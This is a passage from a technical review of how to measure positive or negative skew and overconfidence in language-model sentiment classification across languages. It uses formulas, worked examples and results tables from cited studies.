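Raw error counts can suggest the wrong direction of skew if one class is more common. Suppose a Japanese shop receives 800 positive and 200 negative reviews and classifies them with mDeBERTa. At the error rates above, the model would label about 61 positive reviews negative and 31 negative ones positive. The shop would see 77% positive reviews instead of 80%, even though the model leans positive. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it would see 54% instead of 50%. An evaluator should therefore report error rates for each class, and use the real mix of texts only to estimate how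 the errors change the overall share of positive labels.

Neutral texts are especially useful for detecting a lean in a three-class test because a model can mislabel them as either positive or negative. Any error on a negative text is too positive, and any error on a positive text is too negative.

### Signed differences from human ratings

If people and models rate texts on a scale, the obvious measure of skew is the average signed difference:

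$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's rating of text $i$ and $h_i$ is the average human rating. A positive $d$ suggests positive skew, but two other faults can also make $d$ positive.

| Fault | Ratings of happy texts | Ratings of unhappy texts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive skew | Too high | Too high |
| Compression | Too low | Too high |
| Exaggeration | Too high | Too low |

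Suppose a model moves every rating halfway towards 5.5, the middle of a scale from 1 to 10. It gives 3.75 to a complaint that people rated 2, and 7.25 to a compliment they rated 9. With eight of these complaints and two of these compliments, $d$ is about +1, which looks like positive skew. With five of each, $d$ is zero. A test made up mostly of complaints therefore can't distinguish positive skew from a pull towards the middle.

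Both compression and exaggeration occur. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a paper on clinical scoring, cites several studies in which models avoided the ends of the scale. *Limitations in cultural context* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found exaggeration in Chinese when it compared models with native speakers on 200 words and 225 sentences. The models overstated how strong the feeling was, especially for words about the senses and for ironic sentences. A test that used only labels would have missed this, because the models largely agreed with people on whether something was positive or negative.

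Fitting a line to the ratings separates the faults:

$$m_i - 5.5 = a + b\,(h_i - 5.5)$$

The intercept $a$ measures skew at the middle of the scale. A slope $b$ below 1 means compression, and one above 1 means exaggeration. Random error in the human ratings lowers $b$, so a test with few raters will make a model's scores look more compressed than they are.

LLaMA 2 7B gave every text a score of about 8, so it would have a slope close to 0 and an intercept of roughly 2. "Optimistic" describes only part of this fault, because the scores are also compressed into a narrow range, around 8 rather than the middle of the scale.

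### Two measures of label bias

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measure a model's preference for certain labels in two ways. The first uses the probabilities that the model gives to the labels. Let $\hat p^{\,\ell}(y)$ be the average probability of label $y$ on texts whose correct label is $\ell$. Averaging these values over the correct labels gives every class equal weight:

$$\hat p(y)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{\ell\in Y}\hat p^{\,\ell}(y),\qquad \text{BiasScore}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y\in Y}\left|\hat p(y)-\frac{1}{|Y|}\right|$$

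$Y$ is the set of labels. If a model's average probabilities are 0.50 for positive, 0.20 for neutral and 0.30 for negative, its BiasScore is about 0.17. This is how much probability would have to move from "positive" to the other two labels to make all three equal.

The second measure is the relative standard deviation (RSD) of the accuracies by class:

$$\text{RSD}=\frac{1}{acc}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|}(acc_i-acc)^2}$$

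Here $acc_i$ is the accuracy on class $i$ and $acc$ is the overall accuracy. For GPT-5.4 in French, the class accuracies are 3.8 points above and below the overall 95.4%, so its RSD is 0.04.

The two measures can give very different results. A model that gives every text a 55% probability of being positive and 45% of being negative has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but it labels everything positive. It gets all the positive texts right and all the negative ones wrong, so its RSD is 1, the maximum for two equally common classes. Conversely, a model's probabilities may favour one label while its answers stay balanced, because the texts are easy enough to classify correctly despite that preference. Reif and Schwartz warn that this hidden bias could affect the answers on harder texts.

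Neither RSD nor BiasScore shows the direction of a bias. GPT-5.4's RSD would still be 0.04 if the model had favoured positive reviews by the same amount, so an evaluator also has to state which label benefits. RSD needs only the model's answers, while BiasScore requires label probabilities, which some chatbot providers don't give to users.

### Opposite labels for the same text

Parallel items make it possible to look for skew between languages. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, ran four encoders on 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations. They turned each answer into a score $S$ from −1 to 1. A positive label with a confidence of 0.9 became 0.9, a negative label with the same confidence became −0.9, and a neutral label became 0. For each pair they then calculated

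$$B_i=S_{E,i}-S_{B,i}$$

$$I_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if one score is above } 0.1 \text{ and the other below } -0.1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The directional bias $B_i$ is above 0 if the English version scores as more positive than the Bengali one. The average of $I_i$ is the polarity inversion rate, the share of pairs that get clearly opposite labels. The last two columns of the table give the average absolute difference between the scores for the formal and colloquial registers of written Bengali.

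| Encoder | Inversion rate | Average directional bias | Difference, formal | Difference, colloquial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | 3.6% | 0.057 | 0.286 | 0.266 |
| Tabularis | 8.6% | 0.002 | 0.239 | 0.161 |
| IndicBERT | 20.0% | 0.106 | 0.459 | 0.292 |
| mDistilBERT | 28.7% | −0.066 | 0.456 | 0.379 |

mDistilBERT scored Bengali as more positive than English, XLM-T and IndicBERT did the opposite, and Tabularis had almost no lean. In one pair, mDistilBERT gave −0.98 to "This is a complete disaster and I hate it" and +0.53 to the Bengali original.

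A lean still doesn't explain most of mDistilBERT's errors. Over both registers, its Bengali and English scores for each pair differed by 0.417 on average, but the net lean was only 0.066. Pairs in which Bengali scored higher therefore account for about 58% of the total difference, and pairs in which English scored higher account for about 42%. The model mixes up positive and negative in both directions, slightly more often in favour of Bengali. Judged only by its average directional bias, it would seem more even-handed than IndicBERT, although it inverts more pairs.

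The formal register, which has old verb forms and many words from Sanskrit, caused larger differences in every encoder. The difference was 57% larger than for colloquial text in IndicBERT and 8% larger in XLM-T. Lia and Dipta attribute this to web text being mostly colloquial, and it is plausible that scarce data would have this effect within a single language. But they don't report inversions or directional bias by register, so the larger differences aren't evidence of a more positive lean.

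The study has no human labels, so when a pair is inverted, at least one answer is wrong, but it is unclear which. Neutral sentences may also inflate the inversion rate. IndicBERT scored "In football this is called the killer ball or the final ball" at +0.67 in English and −0.81 in Bengali, though the sentence expresses no attitude. An encoder without a neutral class has to label such a sentence positive or negative, and a small change in wording can reverse the label.

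### Positive and negative leans in chatbots

Krugmann and Hartmann (2024) report in *Sentiment Analysis in the Age of Generative AI* that GPT-3.5 leans positive and GPT-4 leans negative. They tested both models and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA 2 on 3,120 English texts, half positive and half negative. GPT-3.5 labelled 14% of the negative texts positive, while GPT-4 labelled 9% of the positive texts negative. LLaMA 2 leaned slightly positive and labelled 90.9% of the texts correctly.

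They also ran a three-class test on 792 texts. GPT-3.5 labeled 27% of the neutral texts positive, and LLaMA 2 labeled 21% positive. GPT-4 mislabeled neutral texts as positive about as often as negative, so its negative lean in the first test didn't carry over. The large LLaMA 2 model clearly distinguished happy texts from unhappy ones, so the 7-billion-parameter model's nearly constant ratings aren't typical of the whole family.

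*To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) covers only neutral texts, but many more of them: 7,323 English tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments. The table shows the percentage of these texts that each model labelled positive or negative.

| Model | Tweets: positive / negative | Comments: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 / 21.9 | 32.8 / 42.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 / 33.3 | 17.1 / 54.5 |
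| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 / 26.5 | 26.1 / 52.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 / 35.5 | 25.8 / 60.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6 / 39.1 | 10.6 / 80.6 |

All five models leaned negative on the comments. On the tweets, three leaned clearly positive, DeepSeek leaned neither way and GPT-4 leaned slightly negative. The paper's text describes all five as leaning positive on the tweets, but its chart contradicts this for GPT-4. The same model can therefore appear to lean positive or negative depending on where the texts come from.

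The models got most of the neutral texts wrong, but some of these errors may come from different definitions of "neutral". The people who labelled the comments were looking for emotions such as joy or anger, so they would have marked a calm criticism as neutral, while a sentiment classifier could reasonably call it negative.

This makes results from single datasets hard to interpret. In Karakaş and Şimşek's test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70.1% of neutral Turkish reviews positive. That is more than on either English dataset, but the two English results differ by 23 percentage points.

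There is little to compare for languages with less data than Turkish, and nobody seems to have published a table showing how often a current chatbot's sentiment errors in such a language are too positive or too negative. *SERENGETI* (2022) reports that its encoder for African languages did best on positive classes and worst on negative ones in sentiment tests. This would fit a positive skew, but the negative texts may also have been harder to classify.

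### Label priors

A label prior is the probability that a model gives each label before the text has any influence. If the prior favours "positive", the model should label a text positive when the text contains little evidence of sentiment.

In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trace this preference to three sources: the label words, the prompt with its examples, and the kind of text being classified. They showed the effect of the kind of text with GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model. When they gave it random English words, it had no preference between "neutral" and "hate". When they used random words from a collection of tweets about hate speech, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%, although the two classes were nearly equally common there. Random words from film reviews caused no such shift between "positive" and "negative".

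The same method can measure a sentiment prior in any language, without labelled texts:

1. Collect all the words from a set of unlabelled texts.
2. Draw random words until they match the average length of a text.
3. Put them into the usual prompt and record the probability of each label.
4. Repeat this 20 times and average the results.
5. Do the same with random words from the language in general. The difference between the two averages shows the effect of the kind of text.

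The random words have to be real words. Some researchers have used "N/A" as an empty text, but GPT-J's response to "N/A" was itself biased. When Fei and colleagues used that response to correct the model's sentiment labels, the corrected labels leaned positive.

A fixed preference for the word "positive" can't explain the results of Chen and colleagues, because several of their models leaned one way on tweets and the other way on comments. A prior that depends on the kind of text could explain them, but they didn't measure one.

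Reif and Schwartz measured LLaMA 2's label bias on 279 English tasks. With zero or two examples in the prompt, the base versions had an RSD of around 0.9 and the chat versions at least 0.6, so the models must often have done well on some classes while failing on others. The bias was usually lower, but still considerable, on 18 tasks with interchangeable labels such as A and B, so it didn't depend only on what the labels mean.

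These results make it plausible that LLaMA 2 also had a strong prior in the 2024 ratings. They don't show that the prior was positive, because the measures give its strength but not its direction, and the tasks cover much more than sentiment. The 2024 study also asked for a number instead of a label, so the model may have preferred a particular number regardless of the sentiment it stood for.

### Preferred numbers

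LLaMA 2's answers of about 8 could reflect a general tendency to write 8. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tested for such tendencies by asking models for random numbers within a range. Llama and Prometheus tended to write the highest numbers, Qwen and Mistral often wrote 1, and Gemma tended to write numbers at both ends of the range. These tendencies changed considerably when the prompt also described a rating task, so an evaluator has to measure them with the actual task in the prompt.

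If LLaMA 2 preferred the highest number, it would answer 10. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a closer parallel, a model that preferred 4 on five-point scales when rating other models' answers. Reordering the scale's descriptions or renaming the scores changed most models' ratings only slightly.

Reversing the meaning of the scale is the best test. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) does this by swapping which numbers mean good and bad, converting the answers back and comparing the change with the variation between repeated runs on the original scale. On the 2024 scale, 1 would now mean absolutely happy and 10 absolutely unhappy. Suppose a model reads a text as $s$ on the original scale and then adds $k$ because it likes high numbers. Its answers $r$ on the original scale and $r'$ on the reversed one are

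$$r=s+k,\qquad r'=(11-s)+k$$

and solving for the two unknowns gives

$$s=\frac{r+11-r'}{2},\qquad k=\frac{r+r'-11}{2}$$

If LLaMA 2 answers 8 both times, then $k$ is 2.5 and $s$ is 5.5, the middle of the scale, so its optimism would be entirely a preference for a number. If it answers 8 and then 3, $k$ is 0 and $s$ is 8, so it does rate the writer as happy. The formula becomes less reliable near the ends of the scale, where a model can't answer higher or lower.

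Wang and colleagues found this effect in recent models when they reversed the scale for film reviews. But a preference for numbers can't explain the leans that Krugmann and Hartmann or Rajiv and colleagues found, because those models answered with words.

### Training on human preferences

Training on human preferences rewards agreeable answers, so it might also make a model too generous when it judges other people's texts. If so, the chat version of a model should lean more positive than its base version.

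The available results don't support the general claim that preference training makes models optimistic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had this training but leaned in opposite directions on the same texts. The three chatbots from 2026 also had it, and they lean slightly negative. Krugmann and Hartmann suggest that the contrast between the two GPT models could offer clues about how OpenAI fine-tuned them. The weaker claim that different fine-tuning produces different leans could still be true.

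Reif and Schwartz compared base and chat versions of LLaMA 2. The chat versions had more even accuracy between classes, but their average probabilities were often further from even, giving a higher BiasScore. These measures don't show whether the change favoured positive labels. Besides human preferences, LLaMA 2's chat training used a large collection of solved tasks, some of which probably overlapped with the test.

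A direct test would compare the model's label probabilities just before and just after the preference stage, using the same prompt. Comparing only the base version with the finished chat version would mix the effects of this stage with those of the earlier training on instructions. Nobody seems to have published the direct test for sentiment.

### Surface words in ironic and mixed texts

A model that relies too heavily on individual words will misclassify texts whose words don't match their overall meaning. It will rate sarcastic praise and polite criticism too high, and satisfied reviews that mention a problem too low. This explanation therefore predicts errors in both directions, depending on how people write.

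Rajiv and colleagues found this pattern when they read the reviews their models misclassified. Of the positive French reviews that a chatbot labelled negative, between 67% and 79% contained words such as *mais* ("but") or *problème*. Of the 39 negative Japanese reviews that mDeBERTa labelled positive, 97% expressed their criticism indirectly or framed it positively. For example, some reviewers wrote that they had liked the product before describing how it failed. The chatbots labelled 82% to 85% of these 39 reviews correctly.

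The Japanese result is probably related to how mDeBERTa classifies text. It checks whether the review implies "The sentiment is positive" or "The sentiment is negative" and picks the better-supported statement. A softened complaint offers little support for the negative statement. The French result is less convincing because the researchers don't report how many of the correctly labelled positive reviews also contain *mais*, one of the most common words in French. They also coded the reviews themselves and describe this part of the study as exploratory.

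Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect statistically by counting words from categories such as work, money and family. They found moderate to strong correlations between the share of such words in a neutral text and the error rate. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, with the explanation that the writer wasn't looking forward to the working week. The correlations overstate how well word counts predict errors on single texts, because the researchers first sorted the texts into groups and gave every text its group's error rate, which removes much of the variation between individual texts.

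Irony is the clearest reason that models label text too positively. When a stranded passenger wrote "I love being here for two extra days" in a tweet to American Airlines, LLaMA 2 70B labelled the tweet positive. *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* compared ten models with 300 people on stories built around irony. The models were better than people at some of the smaller inferences, such as those about a speaker's intentions, but worse at deciding whether a remark was ironic. They relied heavily on whether the remark conflicted with its context. One-line reviews and tweets often have no context, so irony in them should be even harder to detect.

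Counting positive and negative words still can't explain LLaMA 2 7B's ratings. One of the 20 texts, "Paying to visit a place of worship, how absurd", contains no word of praise, and a model that only counted such words would rate it low. LLaMA 2 gave it an average rating of at least 7, as it did for each of the other 19 texts.

An evaluator can test this explanation with pairs of texts that describe the same event with and without the misleading words. For example, "Great idea to go to Thailand in the monsoon season" could be paired with "It was a mistake to go to Thailand in the monsoon season". If a model rates the first version as much more positive and people don't, the misleading words caused the difference. A native speaker should write the pairs in each language, because translation can remove the irony.

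### Unbalanced examples

Examples in the prompt can cause a lean if nearly all of them have the same label. Reif and Schwartz gave LLaMA 2 and Mistral models eight examples for each of 197 two-class tasks and varied how many had the more common label. Bias hardly increased until at least seven of the eight examples shared a label.

The choice of examples mattered more. For the base version of LLaMA 2 7B, they tried five sets of eight examples per task. The average RSD was 0.35 with the least biased set for each task and 1.10 with the most biased. Balancing the labels is worthwhile, but an evaluator who sees a lean should also try a different set of examples.

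Solved examples can't be the cause of the best-known leans. Buscemi and Proverbio used none, nor did Rajiv and colleagues, and Krugmann and Hartmann found their main results without them.

### Scarce data

If scarce training data makes models lean positive, the lean should be stronger in languages with less of it. LLaMA 2's ratings barely differed between English and Japanese, although its pretraining data contained about 900 times as much English. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since the model may have been giving 8 by default, regardless of the text.

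The Bengali results don't fit well either. Scarcity predicts that encoders score Bengali as more positive than English, and only mDistilBERT did.

The best support comes from a different task, rating the quality of chatbot answers. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots and four reward models, which are models trained to score answers, on professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Answers in languages with less text in Common Crawl received higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between the amount of text and the score was −0.81, where −1 would mean that scores rise with every step down in the amount of text. For the chatbots, the average scores for the highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

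Two further models gave similar results. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 mini leaned most towards positive labels in Hindi, Hebrew and Greek, and least in English, Korean and Japanese. Plenty of text exists in Korean and Japanese, but neither uses the Latin alphabet, so script alone doesn't explain the effect.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that models give higher scores when they are uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how improbable a model found each answer:

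$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log P(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}, c)$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_T$ are the tokens of the answer and $c$ is the question. Because every language has the same answers, a higher average means the model finds the language less familiar. Languages with a higher average also got higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.81), but scores still differed by language after the researchers accounted for NLL. Within a single language, when a model found an answer to an ordinary chat question less probable, that answer tended to get a lower score. That comparison isn't a clean test of uncertainty, because NLL also grows with the length of an answer. So the link with the amount of text is well supported, but the reason for it is unclear.

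These results may not carry over to sentiment, because a model can overrate the quality of a Hindi answer without labelling its sentiment as positive. The languages with high scores also include Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, which have far more text than Wolof or Luganda.

A weaker version of the scarcity explanation fits more of the evidence. In an idealized classifier, the odds of a positive label depend on the prior and on the text:

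$$\frac{P(\text{pos}\mid x)}{P(\text{neg}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})}\times\frac{P(x\mid \text{pos})}{P(x\mid \text{neg})}$$

Suppose the prior is 60% positive (odds of 1.5) and $x$ is a mildly critical review. If the model reads English well, the text might favour "negative" by 4 to 1. The odds of "positive" then fall to 1.5/4, a probability of 27%, so the model labels the review correctly. If the model reads Swahili poorly, the same review might favour "negative" by only 1.2 to 1. The odds of "positive" are then 1.25, a probability of 56%, so the model labels the review incorrectly.

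If a model's prior favoured "negative", the same weakness would produce too many negative labels. Scarce data would then strengthen whichever lean the model already has. This could explain why encoders lean in different directions in Bengali, but Lia and Dipta didn't measure the encoders' priors.

Tamil is a good language for testing both versions because decision models built on Qwen3.8 lose far more accuracy in it than those built on Gemma 4. An evaluator could give both groups the same native Tamil reviews, labelled by Tamil speakers, and a comparable English set. If poor knowledge of a language makes models optimistic, the Qwen3.8 models' lean should become more positive from English to Tamil than the Gemma 4 models' lean does. If poor knowledge only strengthens the prior, the lean should grow in whichever direction the models favour when given random Tamil words. Because both groups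 get the same Tamil texts, a difference between them could not come from the texts or from how Tamil speakers write.

### Rerunning the LLaMA 2 test

Rerunning the 2024 test on both the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 7B, with the scale running in both directions, could answer most of the question about that model. Ten runs per text and language would produce 8,000 ratings, which a single computer can handle. Replacing some texts with random words would show what ratings the models give when there is nothing to rate.

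| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 8 on both scales | A preferred number |
| About 8 on the original scale and 3 on the reversed one, even for random words | A prior for happy ratings |
| The same pattern only in the chat version | Training after the base model |
| Ratings that are too happy only for ironic or mixed texts | Surface words |
| A lean that grows from English to Japanese | Scarce data |
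| Many answers without a usable number | The model isn't doing the task |

More than one explanation could be right. For example, the chat version might have a prior for happy ratings that is stronger in Japanese. The first row is the one to check first, because if a model writes 8 on both scales, its ratings don't measure mood.

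## Measuring overconfidence across languages

Confidence matters most when software acts on it. A company might let a program file any complaint it labels with more than 90% confidence and send the rest to a person. Outside English, the best-studied recent models lose more accuracy than confidence, so more automatic decisions are wrong. It is less clear how much scarce data contributes to this gap. Most studies that compare languages use exam or trivia questions, and their results only partly follow the amount of text in each language.

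### Sources of a confidence figure

When a model chooses from a fixed set of labels, researchers usually measure its confidence by the probability it gives to the chosen label. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the margin, the highest probability minus the second highest. If the model gives a review probabilities of 0.50 for negative, 0.45 for neutral and 0.05 for positive, the margin is only 0.05, so the choice was close.

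When a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, an evaluator can run the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0 and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten runs give "negative", the confidence is 80%. Free-text answers need an extra step, because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

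Agreement between runs is not very informative when a model's labels hardly vary. In Wang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not change its label for any film review between the two runs, so its agreement would be 100% even on the reviews it got wrong.

Researchers can also ask the model to write its confidence as a number ("90%") or a phrase ("I'm fairly sure"). This works with any chatbot, but the stated confidence is generated text and needn't match the model's probabilities. They can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence.

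### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$. This invented example has 100 Swahili reviews in three bins.

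| Confidence | Reviews | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20 | 50% | 12 | 60% | 10 |
| 60% to 80% | 30 | 70% | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 15 = 9.5%. The model's average confidence is 78.5% and its accuracy is 73%, so it is overconfident by only 5.5 points overall. The two figures differ because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin, and ECE counts gaps between confidence and accuracy in both directions. A high ECE alone therefore does not prove that a model is overconfident.

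A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify errors. For example, a model that is 73% confident in every answer and right 73% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't show which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

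ECE also comes out too high on small tests, because random variation in a bin counts as an error in either direction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model labels 100 texts, with its confidence spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%. Its measured ECE would be about 7% on average, although the true value is zero. With 10,000 texts, it would be about 0.7%. If an evaluator has 200 texts in Hausa and 5,000 in English, the model will probably look worse calibrated in Hausa even if it isn't.

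How ECE is averaged can reverse a comparison between languages. When Du and colleagues calculated ECE for each test and then averaged the results, it was 7.2% in English and 9.5% in both Swahili and Tamil. When they pooled each language's answers, it was 5.2% in English, 4.3% in Swahili and 5.0% in Tamil. Pooling lets overconfidence on one task cancel underconfidence on another, while calculating ECE separately for each test is noisy with only about 100 items per test. The tests also differed between languages. Confidence minus accuracy on parallel items is a safer basis for comparing languages.

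The measurement also depends on where the confidence figure comes from. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the ECE of Llama 3 on open-ended trivia questions and maths problems in several languages.

| Source of confidence | Trivia: English / other languages | Maths: English / other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 13.5% / 33.9% | 18.9% / 42.9% |
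| Average margin between the top two tokens | 10.6% / 34.8% | 15.9% / 41.1% |
| Probability that the answer is "true" | 19.2% / 31.7% | 11.0% / 12.6% |
| Number written by the model | 26.9% / 41.1% | 12.8% / 23.8% |

On the maths problems, the gap between English and the other languages was 24 points with one source of confidence figures and less than two with another. An evaluator who reports that a model is badly calibrated in Bengali should therefore name the source. English still did better with all four sources. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also reports a consistent advantage for English in a comparison of hedging phrases, stated numbers, agreement and token probabilities in seven languages.

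### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

On English parallel items, the 25 decision models that Du and colleagues tested were well calibrated on average, with confidence only 0.4 points above accuracy. In the other 13 languages, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Overconfidence was therefore about 1.6 points higher, calculated from unrounded figures (95% interval 1.2 to 2.2).

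It grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. Many of the individual results are uncertain, but 167 are clearly above zero and only one is clearly below. The table shows seven of the languages. Its last column gives the accuracy of the answers that pass a threshold chosen to give 95% accuracy in English.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Growth in overconfidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
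|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 3.5 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 2.7 | 90.0% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 2.7 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 2.3 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 93.8% |

Overconfidence grew most in the languages where accuracy fell most. Scarce data could explain this, since Swahili and Tamil have less text than German or Chinese, but the languages differ in many other ways.

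The growth in overconfidence also depended on the task. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so overconfidence didn't grow. It grew by 5.9 points on the inference test and 4.7 on the toxicity test, but only 0.1 on topic labels. It grew by 1.9 points on human translations and not at all on items the researchers had translated with a language model.

Models with the same base and nearly the same accuracy can differ a lot in confidence. Two decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.0 and 16.1 points of accuracy in Tamil, but the first became 2.8 points more overconfident and the second became 10.9 points more overconfident. Across all models and languages, differences between models with the same base explain 22% of the variation in overconfidence and 3% of the variation in accuracy loss. The training developers add to a base model therefore seems to affect confidence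 more than accuracy loss.

### A threshold that fails in Tamil

For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the English answers that passed were correct. On average, 85% of the English answers passed. They then applied each model's threshold to the same items in Tamil, where 80% of the answers passed and 90.0% of those were correct.

Suppose a company uses such a threshold on 10,000 messages in each language.

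| | English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Messages accepted automatically | 8,500 | 8,000 |
| Wrong among the accepted messages | 425 (5%) | 800 (10%) |
| Messages sent to a person | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The program accepts 500 fewer messages in Tamil but makes 375 more mistakes. If its confidence had fallen as far as its accuracy, more doubtful Tamil messages would have gone to a person. The company probably wouldn't notice this from its own records, because the share of accepted messages drops by only five percentage points. Someone who reads Tamil would have to check a sample of the accepted messages to find the mistakes.

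The threshold also lets through more errors than intended in languages with plenty of data. In French, 6.5% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with a target of 5%.

Besides being too high, the model's confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Tamil (AUROC 85.3%) than in English (89.5%). Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, can't improve this separation. A separate Tamil threshold can restore 95% accuracy, but only by accepting far fewer messages.

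Using the same confidence cutoff for every language can also mean that answers in some languages are checked more often than in others. Hossen and colleagues ranked answers in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu by confidence and passed the least confident ones to a larger model. The share passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. In their system, if the small model were confident but often wrong in one language, too few of its answers in that language would go to the larger model.

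### How instruction tuning raises confidence

Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow requests by training it on solved examples, most of them in languages with plenty of data. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training affects how confident a model is when answering in languages missing from those examples. They tuned three small models on each of three collections of examples, then gave them exam questions in up to 42 languages.

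After tuning, the models were more confident in low-resource languages but hardly more accurate. In Yoruba, Gemma 2 2B answered 27.6% of the four-option questions correctly before tuning on the OpenHermes dataset, which included no Yoruba, and 29.6% afterward. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6.8% to 24.0%.

The way models are trained makes this plausible. Training lowers the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct output. The loss keeps falling as $p$ rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so training rewards higher confidence even after the model prefers the correct output. The model uses the same weights for all languages, so training can make its probabilities more extreme in Yoruba even if it teaches the model nothing about Yoruba. Huang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that fine-tuning also contributes by making a model's internal representations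 less varied.

This explains how confidence can rise when accuracy doesn't in a language with little data, but not why a model would become more overconfident in that language than in English. The table gives accuracy and ECE before and after tuning for four of the nine combinations of model and tuning data.

| Model, tuning data | English accuracy | English ECE | Yoruba accuracy | Yoruba ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
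| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 46.1% / 52.9% | 3.2% / 31.1% | 27.6% / 29.6% | 6.8% / 24.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 57.6% / 54.4% | 2.2% / 23.4% | 26.5% / 26.6% | 6.9% / 17.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 57.6% / 57.8% | 2.2% / 11.0% | 26.5% / 31.3% | 6.9% / 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 60.3% / 60.9% | 2.0% / 9.2% | 30.8% / 32.3% | 5.2% / 5.7% |

In all nine combinations, expected calibration error (ECE) rose more in English than in Yoruba. But after the same OpenHermes tuning, Gemma's ECE was 39.5% in Ukrainian, higher than in English or Yoruba, so calibration error does not simply grow with the amount of text available in a language.

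Tuning may have added less overconfidence in Yoruba because the models were so weak in the language to begin with. Before tuning, none of the three scored much above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Suppose tuning doubles the scores that the softmax formula turns into probabilities. If one option has a score of 1 and the other three have 0, the model's confidence rises from 48% to 71%. If the leading score is only 0.2, confidence rises from 29% to 33%. The chosen answer stays the same in both cases, so accuracy doesn't change, but a model with almost no preference gains little confidence.

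Further training can also reduce overconfidence. Before decision tuning, which trains a model to choose between options, Gemma 4 was about as confident in other languages as in English, although its accuracy was 2.8 points lower. Its overconfidence was therefore 3.0 points higher outside English, compared with 1.6 points for the published decision models built on it. Du and colleagues gave the untuned model its questions in chat format, so it had probably already been through instruction tuning. Decision tuning then seems to have reversed some of the overconfidence that instruction tuning caused.

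### High- and low-resource languages compared

If scarce data caused poor calibration, languages with little text would have a clearly higher ECE than languages with plenty. Zhou and colleagues tested this on exam questions in 15 languages. Their high-resource average includes English, so the table also gives the average without it.

| Model | English | High-resource, with English | High-resource, without English | Low-resource |
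|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 21.7% | 23.8% | 23.0% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 24.3% | 24.7% | 29.6% |

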